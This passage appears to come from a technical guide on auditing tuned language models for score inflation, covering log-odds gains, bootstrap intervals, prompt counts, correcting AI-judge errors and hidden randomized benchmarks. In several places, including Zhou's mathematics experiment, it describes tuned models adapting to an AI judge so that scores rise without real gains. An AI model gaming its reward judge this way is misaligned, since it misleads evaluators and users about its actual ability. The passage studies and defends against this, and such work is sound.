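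The audit also needs testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adopts several checks from earlier work on measuring output quality, including a null test on two samples from the same model. That earlier work also used positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. For a chat benchmark, the developer could score the untuned model twice and confirm that no gain appears, then tell it to pad its answers and confirm that the audit flags the higher score. If the audit misses deliberate padding, it can't rule out inflation in a tuned model's score.

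### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two tuned models, A and B, have the same results on a familiar benchmark of 800 prompts. The audit uses 800 new prompts and a held-out judge. Each result is a win rate against a fixed baseline.

| Test | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar benchmark, both models | 20% | 38% | 0.90 |
| Audit, model A | 22% | 27% | 0.27 |
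| Audit, model B | 22% | 36% | 0.69 |

The last column puts the gains on a common scale. Percentage points are a poor unit because a model that already wins 90 percent of the time can't gain 18 more. The log-odds of a win rate p are log(p/(1 − p)), the number that the S-shaped function σ turns back into p, so

$$\text{gain} = \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{estimated inflation} = \text{gain}_{\text{familiar}} - \text{gain}_{\text{audit}}$$

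On a prompt where the untuned model had a 50 percent chance of winning, a gain of 0.90 raises that chance to 71 percent, and a gain of 0.27 raises it to 57 percent. The same formula applies to the share of correct answers on a test with an answer key.

Estimated inflation is 0.90 − 0.27 = 0.63 for model A and 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21 for model B. The developer can use a bootstrap to estimate how far chance could have moved these figures. The developer draws 800 prompts at random from the familiar set, putting each one back after drawing it and keeping its results from before and after tuning together. The developer then does the same with the audit set, recalculates both gains and subtracts one from the other. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences form the interval.

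If results before and after tuning correlate at 0.4 across prompts, the intervals are roughly these:

| Model | Estimated inflation | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0.38 to 0.87 | inflated |
| B | 0.21 | −0.04 to 0.45 | unclear |

Suppose the developer decided beforehand that inflation below 0.2 would not matter. Model A's whole interval lies above that limit, and the best estimate is that 70 percent of its gain is inflation. Model B's results are consistent with both no inflation and inflation of half its gain. The developer can clear a model only if its whole interval lies below 0.2, so model B does not pass even though its interval includes zero.

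The subtraction assumes that a real improvement raises scores equally on both tests. The developer can check this with a few reference models that nobody tuned on the usual judge's preferences, such as two sizes from the same family. If the larger model's lead is 0.3 bigger on the familiar benchmark than on the audit, the familiar benchmark may be more sensitive, and the same 0.3 excess in a tuned model would be weak evidence of inflation.

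### Why a ratio misleads

The school studies often divided one gain by the other. For model A, that gives 0.90/0.27 = 3.3. But the interval for model A's audit gain runs from 0.09 to 0.45, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 10.

The ratio becomes meaningless as the audit gain gets closer to zero. If model A's audit win rate had risen from 22 to 23 percent, the audit gain would be 0.06 and the ratio about 16. If it had fallen to 21 percent, the ratio would be about −15. These two outcomes differ by only 16 prompts out of 800. The difference between the gains would be 0.84 in the first case and 0.96 in the second, and the developer would reach the same verdict in both.

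### How many prompts

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of shared prompts needed to detect a difference of δ between two models:

$$N = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ_D is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' results. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. An evaluator needs 1,028 prompts to tell a model that scores 65 percent from one that scores 60 percent when their results correlate at 0.3, and AlpacaEval has only 805.

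An audit needs more prompts than a measurement of a single gain because it compares two gains, each with its own error. If both sets of prompts are equally noisy, each must be twice as large as the set needed for a single gain. The table uses the same spread as Kotawala's example.

| Difference to detect | Prompts for a single gain | Prompts in each set, to compare two gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 260 | 510 |
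| 5 points | 1,030 | 2,060 |
| 2.5 points | 4,110 | 8,220 |

Settling model B's case would take about 2,300 prompts in each set. Adding prompts to the audit set alone would not be enough, because with the familiar benchmark fixed at 800 prompts, the developer could not reliably detect inflation below 0.25, however large the audit set.

To reduce noise without adding prompts, Miller (2024) suggests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the model answer each prompt several times and the scores be averaged. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong scores, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Re-scoring the same answers with a second judge also takes fewer prompts than testing that judge on a new set, because both judges then score the same mix of easy and hard prompts. If the gains they measure correlate at 0.6 across prompts, the developer needs only 40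 percent as many prompts as with a new set.

All these formulas treat prompts as independent. Arena-Hard's first version took two prompts from each of 250 topics, so a bootstrap should resample whole topics. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap over prompts accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not in training. In Zhou's repeated runs with Gemma, whether inflation appeared at all depended on chance in training. A developer making a claim about a tuning method, rather than a single model, should therefore train several copies with different random seeds.

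The interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of judge and instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches using five wordings of the instructions. With 2,000 matches, 95 percent intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all combinations of judge and wording only 78 percent of the time. Coverage was worse than with 100 matches because more data narrowed the interval around the result from one judge and one wording.

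This noise also adds to the advantage of publishing only the best of many versions. Messing estimates that the best of 27 equally good versions would gain 56 points on Arena's scale under a single judge and wording, enough to turn an even contest into a 58 percent win rate. Averaging over three judges and five wordings cuts this to 32 points. When the number of matches equals the number of votes a new model typically has on the live leaderboard, the projected advantage is 41 points for the single judge and 7 for the average. However, averaging does not remove errors that the judges share.

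### Using people to correct the judge

A developer can use the human sample both to check the judge and to correct for its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops such a correction, with confidence intervals, and finds that a sufficiently accurate judge, once corrected, can give more precise results than human labels alone.

The simplest correction rearranges the formula behind the judge–truth gap to recover the true share of good answers, a, from the judge's pass rate, p:

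$$a = \frac{p-f}{1-n-f}$$

People label a sample of answers to estimate f, the share of bad answers the judge accepts, and n, the share of good answers it rejects. The formula then uses f and n to correct the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers.

The sample must include answers from the tuned model, because tuning can change the judge's error rates. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, combining the error rates from before tuning with the pass rate from after tuning would give an estimated accuracy of about 86 percent, when only about 20 percent of the answers were correct.

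### Llama-3-8B under two other judges

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B to answer prompts and then predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give its answers. GPT-5.4's scores supplied the reward for both. A model that learns to anticipate a judge may well adapt to it, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of which was used in training, re-score the answers.

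They compared the untuned model, a model tuned with reinforcement learning alone, and a model tuned with their own method, which adds a stage of supervised training on the judge's scores. Two judges and four sets of prompts gave eight conditions. In all eight, their method ranked first and the untuned model last on answer quality and prediction accuracy. The same was true of win rate in seven of the eight. In the exception, Arena-Hard with Gemini as judge, their method trailed reinforcement learning alone by half a point.

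The ranking of three models is weak evidence, since it can stay the same even if most of a gain is inflated. The sizes of the gains are more informative. This table gives the win rate of the model tuned with the new method against the untuned model, so 50 percent would mean no gain.

| Prompts | GPT-5.4 (training judge) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 86.5% | 74.8% | 74.9% |
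| AlpacaEval 2 | 63.0% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 56.8% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| WildBench v2 | 63.5% | 69.5% | 62.6% |

On the last three sets, the gain under the held-out judges was about as large as under GPT-5.4, or larger. On HelpSteer2, which also supplied the training prompts, the gain was about a third smaller under the held-out judges. The model may have adapted to GPT-5.4 on familiar kinds of prompt. But the HelpSteer2 win rates come from comparing separate scores rather than from direct choices between answers, so more ties could also have pulled them towards 50 percent.

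The study is encouraging, but it tests an easy case. The starting model had no chat tuning, which left plenty of room for real improvement, and training lasted only about 150 steps. Each condition had a single training run, and no people rated the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect biases that the judges share.

### Hidden tasks drawn at random

Audit prompts are useful only while developers have not prepared for them. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, use game theory to work out what an evaluator gains by hiding a test. In their model, a task f is anything that gives a model θ a score f(θ), and its weight μ(f) reflects how much it matters to people. The evaluator wants a model with a high weighted average score,

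$$u(\theta) = \sum_f \mu(f)\,f(\theta)$$

but knows only some of the tasks. The evaluator announces how the scoring will work, the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator posts its score. The developer cares only about the posted score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gets no reward for work on any other task. When a model has limited capacity, improving it on the listed tasks may also make it worse at the others. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is unaware of some tasks, no fixed public set can guarantee the best model for society. This is a worst-case result whose proof relies on a single unlisted task that outweighs all the others, so it does not show that every public benchmark does harm.

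Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden set after the developer has chosen a model. The developer's best strategy is to maximize the average score under their own belief π̃(f) about which task will come up. The resulting model then falls short of the best one by at most

$$4B \cdot \text{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi), \qquad \text{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f |\mu(f)-\tilde\pi(f)|$$

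where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. If the developer expects each task with a probability equal to its weight, the shortfall is zero.

Suppose writing, mathematics, coding and advice matter equally, at 25 percent each, but the developer expects probabilities of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent. The distance TV is then 0.05, and if scores run from 0 to 100, the shortfall is at most 20 points, a loose guarantee for such a small mistake. The shortfall can never exceed B, so the formula gives no further information once the distance reaches 0.25.

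The evaluator's set of test tasks can be narrow if the developer believes it might be broad, knows which tasks matter to people, and cannot find out which ones will be tested. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks derived from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and eight underlying skills, of which the evaluator knew four. When the test was hidden, a developer who knew all eight skills and had enough sample tasks built a model close to the best possible one. Hiding the test helped less when the developer knew less.

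Keeping the test secret affects only what the developer chooses to work on. Hidden prompts can therefore discourage the developer from reallocating effort, but if GPT-4 also judges the hidden test, adapting the model to GPT-4 still raises its score. In this theory, a task is anything that scores a model, so the same prompts with a different judge count as a different task. An evaluator could therefore also draw the judge at random.

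### How a hidden test leaks

If the evaluator runs the test repeatedly and reveals k tasks after each round, the developer has seen m = kt tasks after t rounds. If the developer knows all the tasks and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance, the limit on the shortfall becomes 4B·m/(m + |F|), where |F| is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, the limit no longer guarantees anything by the seventeenth round.

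Replacing the questions does not solve this. *Design*, a textbook chapter that builds on the same theory, distinguishes hiding the questions from hiding the mix the evaluator draws them from. A benchmark that publishes new questions every month makes memorized answers useless, but developers can still learn that, say, half the questions concern coding. The theory's remedy is to use complaints from users and reviews of what the test leaves out to keep moving the mix towards what people need, faster than developers can learn it.

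Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores noisier. Truong and colleagues derive a number that balances the two, which is about 15 tasks per round for 2,000 tasks, a score variance of 1 and a correction rate of 0.1 per round. An audit can still use the thousands of prompts it requires, because one task in the theory can be a whole set of prompts.

Scores reveal information even when the questions stay secret, because a developer can submit many versions and keep whatever raises the score. The Ladder algorithm limits this by publishing a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. If the best score is 31 and the margin is 1 point, a version that scores 31.4 is reported as 31. The developer learns little from small changes, but small real improvements also go unreported.

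### What the checks cost

Extra AI judges are cheap to run. Lushtaku and colleagues put the cost of Gemma-4-31B at 25 cents per 1,000 verdicts, so scoring two versions of a model on 4,600 prompts would cost about $2.30. But the verdicts are noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with individual human votes was 0.17, and the researchers' own was only 0.2. Training the control copy costs more, and expert raters are likely to be the largest expense.

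Audit sets also become less reliable with reuse. A developer who uses the audit to choose a learning rate is optimizing for it, even without training on any of its prompts. The safest plan is to run the audit once, after making every other choice, and to reserve some prompts for the next model.

A private set lasts longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever keeps it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The owner of the SAT, an American college admissions test, for example, keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators also declare their financial ties to the developers they rate.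 Neither practice would reveal whether the keeper had secretly given the questions to a favoured developer.

Test prompts are easier to keep secret when the models being tested are small and open. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send every prompt to the company that runs it, and the company can store them. An auditor can run an open 8-billion-parameter model and an open judge on their own machine, without sending the prompts to anyone else. But a closed held-out judge would expose the prompts to its owner, so the auditor may have to choose between a wider range of judges and a test that stays usable for longer.

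Adding AI judges helps less than one might expect, because judges from unrelated companies can make the same mistakes, as Gemma and Qwen did in Zhou's experiment. If scores from every AI judge rise but accuracy on the answer key and human ratings do not, the developer should not claim that the model has become more capable.
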